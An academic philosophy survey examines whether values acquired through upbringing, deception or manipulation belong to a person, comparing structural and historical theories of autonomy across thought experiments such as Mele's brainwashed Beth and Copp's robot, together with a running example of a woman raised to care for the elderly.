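Sarah Buss defends a still less demanding view in *Autonomous Action* (2012). In *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, Gerald Taylor (2015) calls most theories of autonomy "active" because they require a person to sanction her motives in some way. This exposes them to the kind of regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's early account. On Buss's passive account, a person need not do anything to make her actions her own. They are her own unless the decisive influence on her intentions is part of human malfunctioning or a symptom of it.

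Taylor's example is Mary, a friendly colleague who one morning answers his greeting with a rude remark. He thinks something must be wrong with her. She is excused only if a condition such as illness shaped what she did, because people can act out of character quite autonomously. On Buss's account, Mary needs only to be functioning minimally well to act autonomously, not flourishing. A blind man or someone with a terminal illness can still act autonomously as long as the condition does not determine his decisions.

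Children who love the people who look after them are functioning well. So Ruth's devotion would pass Buss's test even in variant A, where she has never examined it, provided nothing like an anxiety disorder is behind it. The test avoids the regress, but it depends heavily on our knowing what counts as malfunctioning. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so anyone who applied the test with their manual before then would have concluded that many people's loves were not their own. Taylor thinks the account is also incomplete without an explanation of how autonomy develops, partly because someone can manipulate a healthy person.

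### Attachments that make up the self

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel applies a similar idea to families, religions and countries. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he criticises John Rawls's claim that the self is prior to its ends. Sandel takes this to mean that a person is first of all a chooser, at some distance from all her aims, and he calls this an unencumbered self. He objects that people do not experience all their loyalties as things they chose and could give up. They think of themselves as members of a particular family or heirs to a particular history, and they discover these ties when they ask who they are. Sandel writes that someone incapable of such attachments would be "a person wholly without character, without moral depth".

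Sandel's later book *Justice* (2009) tells the story of a French Resistance pilot in the Second World War who receives orders to bomb his home village. He agrees that the raid is as necessary as the one he flew the day before, and he does not ask his commander to spare the village. But he asks to be excused, because he cannot be the one who does it. Sandel thinks we admire the pilot because we see his reluctance as a recognition of who he is, though some people will call it squeamishness.

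In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), Will Kymlicka accepts, as Frankfurt does, that nobody can examine her life from a position outside all her ends. But he argues that liberals need only the claim that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination", which could be true of each end even if a person must always rely on some of the others. Kymlicka also points out that Sandel accepts that people can help redraw the boundaries of their identity. If a person can do that, she can ask whether she should go on being the kind of person she is. It is hard to see what Sandel and the liberals would still disagree about.

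They may partly be answering different questions. Kymlicka is concerned with which ends a person may question, while the pilot's story is about what one man can bring himself to do. A mother can ask whether her love for an addicted son is ruining her life, conclude that it is, and still be unable to stop loving him. So a person can be free to examine an attachment and yet unable to give it up. Ruth can question her devotion even though it is part of her, and it remains part of her when she does.

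### Roles people are born into

Much of what Ruth cares about came with her place in the community, as a daughter and as a girl the elders expected to help. People usually take on a job's obligations by agreeing to do it. In *Role Obligations* (1994), the American philosopher Michael Hardimon points out that nobody agrees to become a sister or, in most cases, a citizen. He thinks such roles can still create real obligations. The danger is that society could then force people into roles, as the navy once forced men to serve on its ships.

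As a safeguard, Hardimon requires the role to be reflectively acceptable, meaning that the person would accept it if she reflected on it. Whether she would depends on whether the role is, in some sense, meaningful, rational or good. She need not have reflected on it already, so in variant A Ruth's place in the community binds her if she would accept it on reflection, even though she has never thought about it. Royce counted a person as loyal to a family tie only if she recognised it as hers. Hardimon is more demanding than Royce in only one respect, which is that the role itself has to deserve acceptance.

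In *Social Goodness* (2023), Charlotte Witt argues that the norms of a social role apply to people because they occupy it, whether or not they accept it. She calls this externalism and compares social roles to crafts. A carpenter, even one who no longer cares, ought to measure carefully because of what carpentry is for.

This may be right about norms, but it is weak support for ownership. If a norm applies equally to a daughter who loves it and one who detests it, the fact that it applies cannot make it either daughter's own. Witt's comparison is more helpful about how people learn. An apprentice begins by copying, but she also learns why the work is done a particular way, which lets her criticise it. When Ruth learned why nobody should hurry an old man, she learned to notice when people were being worn down, and she could later see it in the women who nursed him.

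Witt also claims that only her externalist model can explain how people create themselves using norms that are new to them, a puzzle close to the one that led Callard to write about aspiration. Moretti, in *Witt on social role normativity and the paradox of self-creation* (2026), replies that the puzzle does not favour externalism, because Kantian and Hegelian internalists can explain self-creation in much the same way as Witt. If Moretti is right, we can accept that Ruth acquired new standards through something like an apprenticeship without settling whether those standards bound her from outside.

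### Being hers and being good for her

In *Justice*, Sandel also discusses Robert E. Lee, who opposed the secession of the Southern states in 1861 but could not bring himself to fight against Virginia. He resigned from the United States Army and went on to lead the army of a government fighting to preserve slavery. His loyalty to Virginia may have been as much a part of him as anything could be, which helps explain what he did but does not make it right.

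Frankfurt accepts that what other people love may require them to destroy what we love, even when neither side has made a mistake. The two sides may then have no choice but to separate or fight. Yet he also says that wholehearted love is the only legitimate authority on what a person should care about, which gives her very little reason to listen to anyone who thinks her love is harming her.

Velleman describes some fundamentalist Christian students who felt that a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatened their identities. If they literally could not exist without their religious commitments, they could refuse to reconsider them on grounds of self-preservation. Velleman thinks changing their minds would disrupt only their picture of themselves, and that they would still exist to form a new one. The disruption would still be bad for them and may justify some reluctance, but much less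 than a threat to their existence would.

A woman raised to put everyone else first may be as attached to that value as Lee was to Virginia, and it may be wearing her out. In variant C, suppose Ruth becomes certain that caring for the old is her deepest commitment. She then knows that giving it up would hurt her badly and might leave her unsure for a time who she was. To decide whether to give it up, she also has to consider what the work is doing to her and to the other women, and who would go to the old man when he rang.

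## History: whether the way a value was acquired can make it not one's own

Frankfurt thinks love can have any cause, and so can anything else a person is wholehearted about. If someone acts on a desire and has no reservations about having it, then as far as his moral responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way". He adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind, because otherwise it is not genuinely his. On this view, Ruth can tell whether her devotion is her own without knowing anything about her childhood.

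The philosopher Don Locke asked Frankfurt about a devil or a neurologist who arranges someone's desires in just the right way, and John Martin Fischer later raised the same problem. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) quotes Frankfurt's reply to Fischer. Frankfurt says that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and that the person is then responsible for the choices it leads to. He argues that circumstances we do not control shape all of us anyway, and he thinks it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or somebody's plan.

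If he is right, the origin of a formative commitment is no reason to object to it. But the same reasoning applies to values that a neurologist installed last night.

### Radical reversal

Mele imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She may have no reservations about what she does, since the killer had none. If so, Frankfurt would have to hold her responsible. Mele thinks it is easy to feel that she is not responsible, even if some readers ultimately reject that verdict.

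In an earlier example of Mele's, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for philosophy. She supposes that her old life had gone stale, and when she reflects on her new one she approves of it completely. Mele argues that since the two women now have the same values, only their pasts can explain why Ann is free in her work and Beth is not. McKenna compares the historical view to how we classify sunburn, since a burn that looks exactly like a sunburn isn't one unless the sun caused it.

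These examples are about freedom and responsibility, and a person might be responsible for acting on a value that was not fully her own. But the same reaction seems to apply to ownership. Many people would probably say that the kind woman's cruelty is not really hers before asking whether to blame her for it.

Mele draws a general condition from such cases, which he labels NFMR. Under this condition, a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what she does, if four things are all true:

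1. For years, until the manipulators reached her, her values kept her from even wanting to do that sort of thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recently, by manipulation that she did not consent to and is not responsible for, someone suddenly and radically changed her values, so that the action now attracts her.
4. The change leaves her either unable to hold back, much as Luther was unable to recant, or able to hold back only because of values that the manipulators also gave her and that are radically unlike her old ones.

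Suppose, for example, that the woman could still put the knife down, but only because she worries about prison, as killers do. The manipulators gave her that worry along with everything else, so it does not restore any control she had before.

Accepting NFMR means rejecting Frankfurt's claim, because under NFMR two people in exactly the same inner state could differ in whether they are responsible. But the condition is narrow. At four, Ruth had no long-standing values to erase, and she was not responsible for the few values she had. Mele says this is why he does not use small children as counterexamples to the structural view. The condition also does not apply to the elders in variant D, because they told their stories more than thirty years ago. NFMR protects what a person has already made of herself, so it gives no reason to think that her first values are not her own. Whether deliberately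 shaping a child is a kind of manipulation is a separate question.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele sets out a broader condition, which Weimer examines in *Beyond History* (2009). Roughly, a person does not hold a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and she is now practically unable to get rid of it. Weimer interprets this to mean that a value is in no way your own if you could play no part in acquiring it and cannot shed it now. On that reading, the condition would count against many loves formed in childhood. Mele's wording would count against fewer of them, because nothing can bypass a capacity that a child does not yet have.

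### Christman's first test

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and asks which of the values people find themselves with express their self-government. He does not think coherence can settle this, because brainwashers could make a person's whole life perfectly coherent.

His test has three parts, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

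Christman lets the person concerned judge whether the way a value was formed undermines her autonomy. He says that for any process someone names as destroying autonomy, he can imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. For instance, a man might pay a hypnotist to make him enjoy vegetables, and it would be strange to tell him that his new taste violated his autonomy. Christman includes the requirement about self-reflection because conditioning can be strong enough to control what a person approves of even after she learns about the conditioning.

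Mele objected that a desire can have a good history and still not be autonomous. In his example, which Weimer retells, Alice is an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become a heroin addict so that she can study the experience firsthand. She develops the craving on purpose, so it passes Christman's test. Later she realises the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and judges that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she cannot. Her craving still counts as autonomous under the test, because the test concerns only how the craving developed.

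In correspondence with Mele, Christman was willing to require that the person be minimally rational now as well as in the past. That requirement does not help with Alice, whose reasoning is sound but has no effect on what she wants. Christman's published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), suggests that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, meaning a person's power to put her desires to good effect. It also extends the test from desires to values and character traits.

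Christman admits in the reply that two problems remain. What someone would have done in imagined circumstances can depend on irrelevant accidents. And a person's opinion of a trait may differ from her opinion of how she got it, as when she loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods her teacher used. If she had known at six what the lessons would be like, she might well have refused to start. A test based on whether she would have resisted would then count against a skill that may now be as much her own as anything about her.

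### Christman's later test

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the trait if she reflected on how it developed. A woman might be devoted to revolutionary politics only because someone kidnapped and tortured her years ago, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her politics on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. But someone who thinks her parents were too strict may still accept the way she turned out, in which case their strictness does not count against her values. The same applies to the piano player, who hates the lessons but not the playing.

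In Christman's sense, a person is alienated from a trait if she feels constricted by it, as if by something outside herself, and wants to reject it. She can have mixed feelings about a trait without being alienated from it, so the test is less demanding than wholeheartedness. She must also be able to change any trait that does alienate her, so Alice no longer passes. And nothing may distort her reflection so badly that its result is guaranteed. Christman's examples of such distortion include drugs, intimidation, and schooling that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions.

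Christman refined the test in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. In this version, a person is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she can pass the test even if she could not reject her basic commitments, as long as sustained reflection would not alienate her from them.

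Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that Christman switches between alienation and deep alienation as the test for lacking autonomy. If only deep alienation rules out autonomy, a woman could be uneasy about her religion every day of her life and still count as autonomous. If milder alienation also rules it out, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholeheartedness requirement that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until there is a particular reason to doubt it.

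Weimer raises a problem that matters more here. How a person would react to her history depends on what her mind is like now. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she would judge it by the values the brainwashers gave her, and she might thank him. She would then pass the test, although her case is one of the main reasons for thinking history matters. Christman could reply that brainwashing distorts her reflection. But after the brainwashing she reasons about her life as well as Ann does, so the only ground for calling her reflection distorted is the origin of her values, which the test was supposed to assess.

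### Ruth B and Ruth D

In variant B, Ruth has compared her life with others and is glad of her devotion. Christman's first test is hard to apply to her, because at four she could not attend to her own upbringing. A four-year-old who understood how her elders were forming her character would be so unusual that we have no idea what she would have resisted. If we instead imagine the adult Ruth looking on, she would probably have allowed the upbringing, and in that case she passes the test.

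The later test is easier to apply because it depends on how the adult would respond. Knowing that she learned devotion by carrying trays does not make Ruth want to give it up. Her schooling may have limited her chances to ask questions, but she has since met people who left the community and families who live differently, so the result of her reflection was not guaranteed.

In variant D, the elders knowingly told the children false stories. Suppose one was about a girl who slept through the bell and found her grandmother dead in the morning. A child who knew that no such girl existed would probably have resisted the lesson, so Ruth seems to fail the first test.

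She would recoil if she found out, but the example doesn't specify from what. She might be furious with the elders, refuse to eat at their table, and still get up at three because the old man is frightened. She would resemble the piano player and pass the later test. Or she might realise that she thinks of the dead grandmother whenever the bell rings, and come to feel that she gets up because of the elders' story. If she still felt this a year later, when the shock had worn off, Christman would say that her devotion is not autonomous. Much probably depends on whether she had other reasons to care about old people by the time she grew up.

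A defender of the structural view might explain this verdict by Ruth's present readiness to recoil. But she may have the same readiness in variant B, since most people would object to being tricked this way. Ruth would then be inwardly the same in both variants, except that only in variant D is there a deceit for her to discover. If we counted the readiness itself as a defect, we would have to count it against her in variant B too, which seems unfair when nobody deceived her there. So if the deceit does make her devotion less her own in variant D, it does so as a fact about her past.

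### A good history or only the absence of a bad one

Some historical views require a person to have had the right kind of past, while others require only that she not have had the wrong kind. Weimer mentions, as one possible requirement, that a person must have been able to reflect rationally on a value while it was developing. No value formed before she could judge it could meet that requirement, but most such values would satisfy a rule against brainwashing.

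Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility requires the right kind of history. On their view, people are directly responsible only for what results from mechanisms they have made their own by taking responsibility for them. Taking responsibility involves coming to see oneself, on the basis of evidence, as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment.

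Mele requires no more than NFMR, which demands only the absence of a certain history, because of instant agents, who have no past. One is Athena, who is created by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. She can drop any of her values at once if she wants to. Mele has argued that nothing prevents her from holding her values autonomously, and if so, she could be responsible for what she does in her first moment. But he has never claimed that Athena is possible. Donald Davidson thought that a being with no past would not yet have thoughts, and Mele regards the question as open.

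Mele invented the minutelings to avoid Davidson's objection. In his thought experiment, technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years and exercise their muscles. They then give each body a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. Because the copy comes from a real mind, the minuteling can have thoughts, though it lives for a minute at most. Mele does not know whether it would be responsible for a decision it made in that minute. He suggests that such stories are hard to judge because they combine something like a child's first responsible action with something only an adult does, such as a gruesome murder.

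Another of his examples makes Fischer and Ravizza's requirement look less attractive. Phil is a generous man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve them. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and takes some credit for it. He did not get his new view of himself from evidence, but few readers would deny him credit for the good deed.

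Having the wrong kind of past therefore seems a stronger reason to doubt that a value is someone's own than having no past. Athena has no past, and if she is possible, it is hard to say whose her values could be if not her own.

### McKenna's defence of the structural view

McKenna is undecided between the two views, but he denies that examples like Beth's have refuted Frankfurt. In his own example, a god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy woman of thirty. She falsely remembers working for years to form her values. She could not give these values up at will, but she can act against them. The same god creates another woman, Suzie Normal, as a fertilised egg and leaves her to grow up. At thirty she happens to be exactly like Suzie Instant. Each woman has to choose between working on an article all weekend and going to her sister's wedding, and both choose to work.

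If people can act freely in a world where earlier events determine everything, Suzie Normal acts freely. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does too, merely because the causes that produced her took an instant rather than thirty years. But Beth could be in the same inner state as Suzie Instant, so if that state is enough for Suzie Instant to act freely, it should be enough for Beth.

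Someone who requires only the absence of a bad history can reply that Beth has a bad history and Suzie Instant does not. McKenna answers with a version of Ann, called Ann*, who absorbed the values of her parents, both obsessive professors, without ever questioning them. If brainwashers replaced these values, we would still doubt that she was free when she acted on the new ones, although she would have lost nothing she had worked for. McKenna suggests that she would have lost the opportunity to shape her values for herself, which she had never used. But Suzie Instant never had this opportunity, so it again seems that we must treat her and Beth alike.

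Another possible explanation is that brainwashing replaces a person's own outlook with someone else's, which we could object to whether or not she had worked to form her own.

McKenna's suggestion is still worth considering because Ann* is very like Ruth in variant A. If what matters is having had an opportunity to shape one's values, then Ruth's unexamined devotion could be her own, provided she had a real chance to examine it at some point. McKenna finds the idea extremely appealing but worries that it may exclude many people. It is unclear how many ever get such a chance, and those who do often know very little about the alternatives, as Ruth did at fourteen.

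He also offers the structural view four ways of explaining why Beth seems unfree:

- Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, because she is also responsible for having become a person with these values.
- The dean and his brainwashers have wronged Beth, and we may confuse our indignation about this with a judgement about her freedom.
- If we vividly imagine dealing with Beth, and she insults our child or cheats us, resentment may no longer seem out of place.
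- We can have good reasons not to blame someone who deserves blame, as when she has just fallen into a coma.

McKenna uses the last of these against Mele, who sometimes asks readers to imagine the sweetest person they know, perhaps a grandmother, as the victim. People may be reluctant to blame their grandmothers for anything.

These explanations work better for blame than for ownership. Nobody would blame Beth for loving philosophy, so reasons for withholding blame cannot explain why that love seems not to be her own. Her colleagues can now count on finding her at her desk on a Saturday, and in that sense the value is attributable to her. But the dean decided what she would live for, against her considered judgement, and it is natural to conclude that she does not govern herself in this part of her life.

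### Keeping a value

Alice's craving for heroin is a problem for the view that a good history is enough to make a value one's own. Weimer concludes that a person must also maintain the value autonomously, whatever its origin.

If a value were a person's own only when she could shed it, that would count against Luther's convictions and a devoted father's concern for his children, both of which seem to be their own. In 1993 Mele proposed a weaker condition, that a person holds a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should. Luther meets this condition because he had no wish to give up his convictions, but Alice does not, because she cannot shed her desire and rationally judges that she should.

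Weimer thinks Mele's condition is too weak. He describes a second addict with exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, who could give up heroin if she decided to. But she thinks only about the next dose, and if she tried to consider the danger, she would persuade herself that everything was under control. She meets Mele's condition, because she could shed the craving if she judged that she should, but the drug has destroyed her ability to make that judgement. Weimer therefore adds an idea from the philosopher Richard Arneson, that an autonomous person stays disposed to review her plans if unexpected evidence calls for it. Suppose Luther had received reliable evidence that a translator had forged the biblical passages he relied on. If he could not have taken it in, we might begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions.

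The review never has to take place. Arneson says a person might go through life without encountering any evidence that called for one, so Ruth could meet this requirement even in variant A.

Another of Weimer's examples is less convincing. In a case he borrows from Mele, CIA agents tell a father that they will make sure his children flourish if he stops caring about them, and will destroy their lives if he does not. Weimer thinks that if the father sees he has a decisive reason to stop caring, but cannot, he is stuck with his love as Alice is with her craving. The father has certainly lost control of something, but he wants to stop only because he loves his children, and it would be very odd to tell him that the love was not his own.

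Ruth in variant C is more like Alice. Ruth thinks the practice uses up women's lives, and if she rationally judges that she should stop caring but cannot stop, her devotion fails Mele's condition. Her case also differs from the father's, because her judgement against her devotion need not come from the devotion itself.

In variant B, we would need to know how Ruth responds to bad news. Suppose the old man next door spends a month in hospital and comes back saying that he slept better there. She may be hurt, ask him about it, and start to wonder whether some of her neighbours would be happier in a ward with a night nurse. But if she can hear it only as ingratitude, her approval of her own life is weaker evidence than it seemed.

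## Upbringing and manipulation: whether forming a child differs from implanting values

The dean's brainwashers gave Beth values that she had already considered and rejected as an adult. Ruth's elders also had a purpose in giving her values, but she had not already settled on a different way to live. Copp thinks this difference is decisive and uses it to argue that an ordinary upbringing does not reduce a person's autonomy.

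### Copp's argument

In outline, the argument is this:

1. Manipulation undermines autonomy by interfering with someone who would otherwise govern herself.
2. A small child does not yet govern herself, because she has no values to govern herself by.
3. Her upbringing gives her values, and so helps to make her someone who can govern herself.
4. While it is doing this, it cannot undermine her autonomy, because she has none yet.
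5. Whether she is autonomous as an adult depends on how she goes on to live, and above all on whether she governs her life by her values.

Copp adds that nobody controls the biological process that produces her either, and we don't conclude from this that nobody can be autonomous.

Copp contrasts the child with Mr Lonely, an unhappy man who joins a religious cult and comes to share its values. This could happen in three ways. First, the members might hint that they will drop him unless he adopts their values, which is manipulation and compromises his autonomy. Second, nobody might mean to pressure him, and neither he nor the members might realise how much he dreads losing his new friends. Copp thinks he is still less than fully autonomous while his values are changing, because he could have understood the change and decided whether to resist it, but did neither. Third, he might see what is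 happening and allow it, because he values friendship and thinks the cult is his best chance of having it. This need not compromise his autonomy at all, just as an adult can emigrate autonomously when she foresees that her new country will change her.

Like Mr Lonely, a child changes without noticing, but she is not neglecting to use an ability she has. Copp therefore offers a closer comparison, a robot whose engineers implant a set of values in its "brain" before they switch it on. The engineers have not manipulated or coerced anyone, because no agent existed until they finished. Copp concludes that the robot might well be autonomous if it then governs its life by those values, although he thinks autonomy requires more. His example concerns what is possible for a designed agent and gives no reason to think that any actual machine governs itself.

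The engineers finish their work before the robot becomes conscious, whereas a child is conscious throughout her upbringing. Copp calls her "a blank slate", but Sripada points out in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) that the evidence against this picture of infants is now overwhelming. Suppose a father trains his timid five-year-old to box. The boy may have no values in Copp's sense, but he cries before every lesson and hides his gloves. Copp can still say that the father is not undermining the boy's autonomy, but the father is working against the boy's existing timidity, which the engineers never had to do with the robot.

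### Indoctrination that starts early enough

Suppose Mr Lonely has a daughter a year after he joins the cult. Its members raise her from birth to believe what he now believes, and they give her the same hints about what happens to people who doubt. If Copp is right, they compromised her father's autonomy but not hers. Indoctrination would then seem excusable as long as it began early.

Copp can reply that the fourth step of his argument is only about damage to existing autonomy and does not imply that every upbringing produces an autonomous adult. On his account, people who govern themselves can reconsider and change their most lasting concerns. If the cult raises a woman who cannot do this, it has not undermined her autonomy, but it has prevented her from becoming autonomous, which may be just as bad.

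A more skilful cult might leave her able to reconsider nearly everything. She changes jobs, drops friends who bore her and argues about politics, but she treats any doubt about the founder as a sign that she is ill. Copp accepts that a person can be autonomous in some parts of her life and not in others, so he could say that this woman governs herself at work but not in her religion. It would be harder to show that she cannot question the founder, since she may simply be convinced that he was right. But if she found a letter in which he admitted to inventing his visions, and still treated her doubt as illness, she would seem to lack the ability that Copp requires.

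Copp's description of a child who cannot resist her upbringing fits only the earliest stages of childhood. A ten-year-old can ask whether a story is true. If the adults answer with a lie, they are deceiving someone who has begun to judge things for herself, so they can no longer claim that there was nobody to manipulate. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* says that manipulation may bypass the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Children probably acquire these capacities gradually and at different ages, so as they grow, Copp's argument becomes a weaker defence against the charge that the people raising them are manipulating them.

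### A child's first responsible acts

Philosophers disagree over whether a child's moral responsibility depends on how she acquired her values. Mele imagines Mickey, a very nice little boy whose kindness to a playmate is arguably the first action for which he is morally responsible. Mike is a rascal who would certainly have been unkind in the same situation, but while he slept, manipulators replaced his values with ones that match Mickey's. In the morning he is kind to his playmate too.

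Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for his good deed. He cannot appeal to his own condition NFMR, because it protects only people with long-standing values for which they are responsible. He points out instead that Mike's new values are very different from his old ones, that Mike did not consent to them, and that Mike would have had no chance of doing the deed without them.

McKenna, who attributes children's first values to luck, has argued that it cannot matter how children acquire them. He suggests a view he calls Little Agent Internalism, on which the content of those values does matter, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. McKenna could therefore treat Mickey and Mike alike and still doubt whether Noggle's Edgar, raised by a crime boss to be cruel, was a competent moral agent at seven. For adults, how they acquired their values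 may still matter.

Mele answers by reversing the story. The manipulators give Mickey the rascal's values, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey was not yet responsible for anything, but he had noticed what happened when he shared his toys or grabbed them, and had adjusted his behavior. Mele thinks that even this modest influence over his own values matters, as do the size of the change and the likelihood that he would not have been unkind without it.

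In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr draws the opposite lesson from children. Constitutive luck is luck in what sort of person one is. Anyone performing her first responsible action, like Mele's child who helps to find a playmate's shoes, has a character that is entirely a matter of luck. Cyr argues that if she can still be responsible, so can Beth, whose character was given to her by brainwashers and is just as much a matter of luck.

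Cyr considers three ways of resisting this:

- Adults do more serious things than children. But we can change the story so that Beth merely tells her father a small lie.
- Adults have greater abilities than children. But this should make Beth more responsible than a child, if it makes any difference.
- Beth has lost a character she had a say in, and a child has not. But people sometimes go through changes as sudden and unchosen as Beth's. Cyr borrows examples from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, including parents who did not want a child and begin to value parenthood the moment it is born. We still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

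Cyr thinks people's histories can make them more or less responsible. He compares two boys who are kind to a sibling, one of whom has previously endorsed the value he places on their friendship. Cyr considers that boy more responsible for his kindness because his character is less a matter of luck. But he thinks a bad history alone cannot remove people's responsibility entirely, and that Beth is slightly responsible, as a child is.

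*Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020), a published reply to Cyr, argues that his argument fails. Cyr and Mele clearly differ on what a child's early efforts are worth. Cyr holds that if a child was not morally responsible for influencing her character, it makes no difference to her luck whether the influence came from her, from someone else or from nobody. Mele thinks it does, and he seems to be right where ownership is concerned. When Ruth was eight and copied the way her aunt waited for an old man to finish his soup, she may have deserved little or no moral credit for it. But she had a part in acquiring that patience, which she would not have had if someone had implanted it while she slept.

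### A whole life arranged in advance

Mele also describes a manipulator who does all her work before the victim is born. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out which zygote would grow into someone who will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It becomes Ernie, who is healthy, rational and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain action is best, and does it, bringing about the event Diana wanted.

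In the version Cova quotes in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, the zygote argument has two premises. The first is that, because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything. The second is that there is no significant difference, for freedom and responsibility, between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other zygote does in a deterministic universe. It follows from these premises that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible.

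Ernie's case is a useful test of Copp's reasoning because Diana never interferes with an existing agent. If Ernie's values are nevertheless not his own, Copp is wrong to think that manipulation requires an existing agent. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, note that views based on bypassing also give no grounds for distinguishing Ernie from anyone else in his universe, since nobody has bypassed any capacity he ever had.

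John Martin Fischer replied in "The Zygote Argument Remixed" (2011) by taking Diana out of the story. An ordinary couple conceive a child with no plan for what he will do at thirty. He has the same genes, experiences and thoughts as Ernie, and he performs the same action. If ordinary people in a deterministic universe can be responsible, so can he, and Fischer does not see how somebody's intentions thirty years earlier could take that responsibility away. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that the couple's son is responsible but denies that Ernie is, solely because Diana had a plan. It will not persuade anyone who already thinks determinism rules out responsibility.

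According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has also suggested that when people hesitate to call victims of manipulation responsible, they are noticing a lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. This may help show that the victims are responsible, but not that their values are their own. Fischer's first reply is more useful here because it applies equally to ownership. Ernie deliberates with the same values as the couple's son, and neither of them ever had others.

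De Marco and Cyr describe another case without a manipulator. Natalie is exceptionally gentle until an electromagnetic storm turns her overnight into someone willing to kill. If we think that the killing does not reflect Natalie's own values, the reason is probably that the storm wiped out her earlier outlook, since nobody planned the change. Nothing wiped out Ernie's outlook, and a normal upbringing does not wipe out a child's, though it may discourage some of her inclinations.

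Diana's plan may still affect what she is entitled to say to Ernie. Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man in it. It would be very strange for this God to blame Ernie. Todd takes this as evidence that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but others explain the strangeness by God's own part in the killing. Edgar's father would be in a similar position if he complained that his son was cruel. Most of us would object to his complaint without concluding that the cruelty was not Edgar's.

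### Being able to answer one's makers

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks a designer's intentions can do deeper harm. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he considers parents who might one day choose genes to improve their children. He accepts interventions that prevent serious illness, because we can presume the child would agree to them. But someone who learns that her parents selected her talents may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

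Parents have always tried to shape their children, so Habermas has to explain what is different about doing it with genes. He answers that upbringing takes place between people who talk to each other. Even a mother who doesn't justify her expectations expresses them to a child who will one day be able to ask for reasons and reject them. A girl whose parents want her to be a violinist can argue, resist practising, and eventually explain to them what they did wrong. She could also complain if they had chosen her genes for musical talent, but recognising what was wrong with their decision would not undo it.

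This exaggerates the difference between choosing a child's genes and raising her. Chosen genes might give a girl a good ear, but they would not make her value music, and she could take up carpentry instead. Nobody can argue with genes they get by chance either, although Habermas would say that those genes don't carry out anyone's intentions. And much of what parents do in the first year has a lasting effect on a child before she can speak. A man who is anxious because nobody came when he cried as a baby may fully understand the cause and remain anxious.

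Habermas's idea is more helpful when we apply it to upbringing itself. The adults who raise a child can make it easier or harder for her to answer them later. If Ruth's elders teach her that the young should nurse the old because the old once nursed them, she may eventually reply that many of these old men never nursed anybody. She can't dispute an invented story like this while she believes it is true. She might ask why the girl in the story slept through the bell, but not why the elders invented the girl. The deceit in variant D therefore prevented Ruth from raising an objection that she was perhaps already old enough to make.

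### How people judge manipulated characters

Several philosophers have tested what people without philosophical training think about such cases. Sripada asked 240 people to read about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs White, calmly considers what to do, kills her, and wholeheartedly approves of having done it. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and raised him to want her dead. The others read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill first, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the chance version, 91 per cent agreed that Bill had killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent in the version where Dr Z raised him.

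These answers may not count against Copp, even though Dr Z started when Bill was an infant. Sripada also asked whether Bill had false or limited information and whether the killing failed to reflect who he was deep down. Answers to these questions statistically accounted for 82 per cent of Dr Z's effect on judgements of free will. People seem to have assumed that a child raised this way would grow up ignorant of alternatives, or at odds with his real self.

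Sripada then gave another 120 people the Dr Z story with an extra paragraph, in which Bill had learned about right and wrong and about different ways to live, knew the truth about Mrs White, and had core values that permitted killing her. Cova reports that a majority now thought Bill had acted of his own free will.

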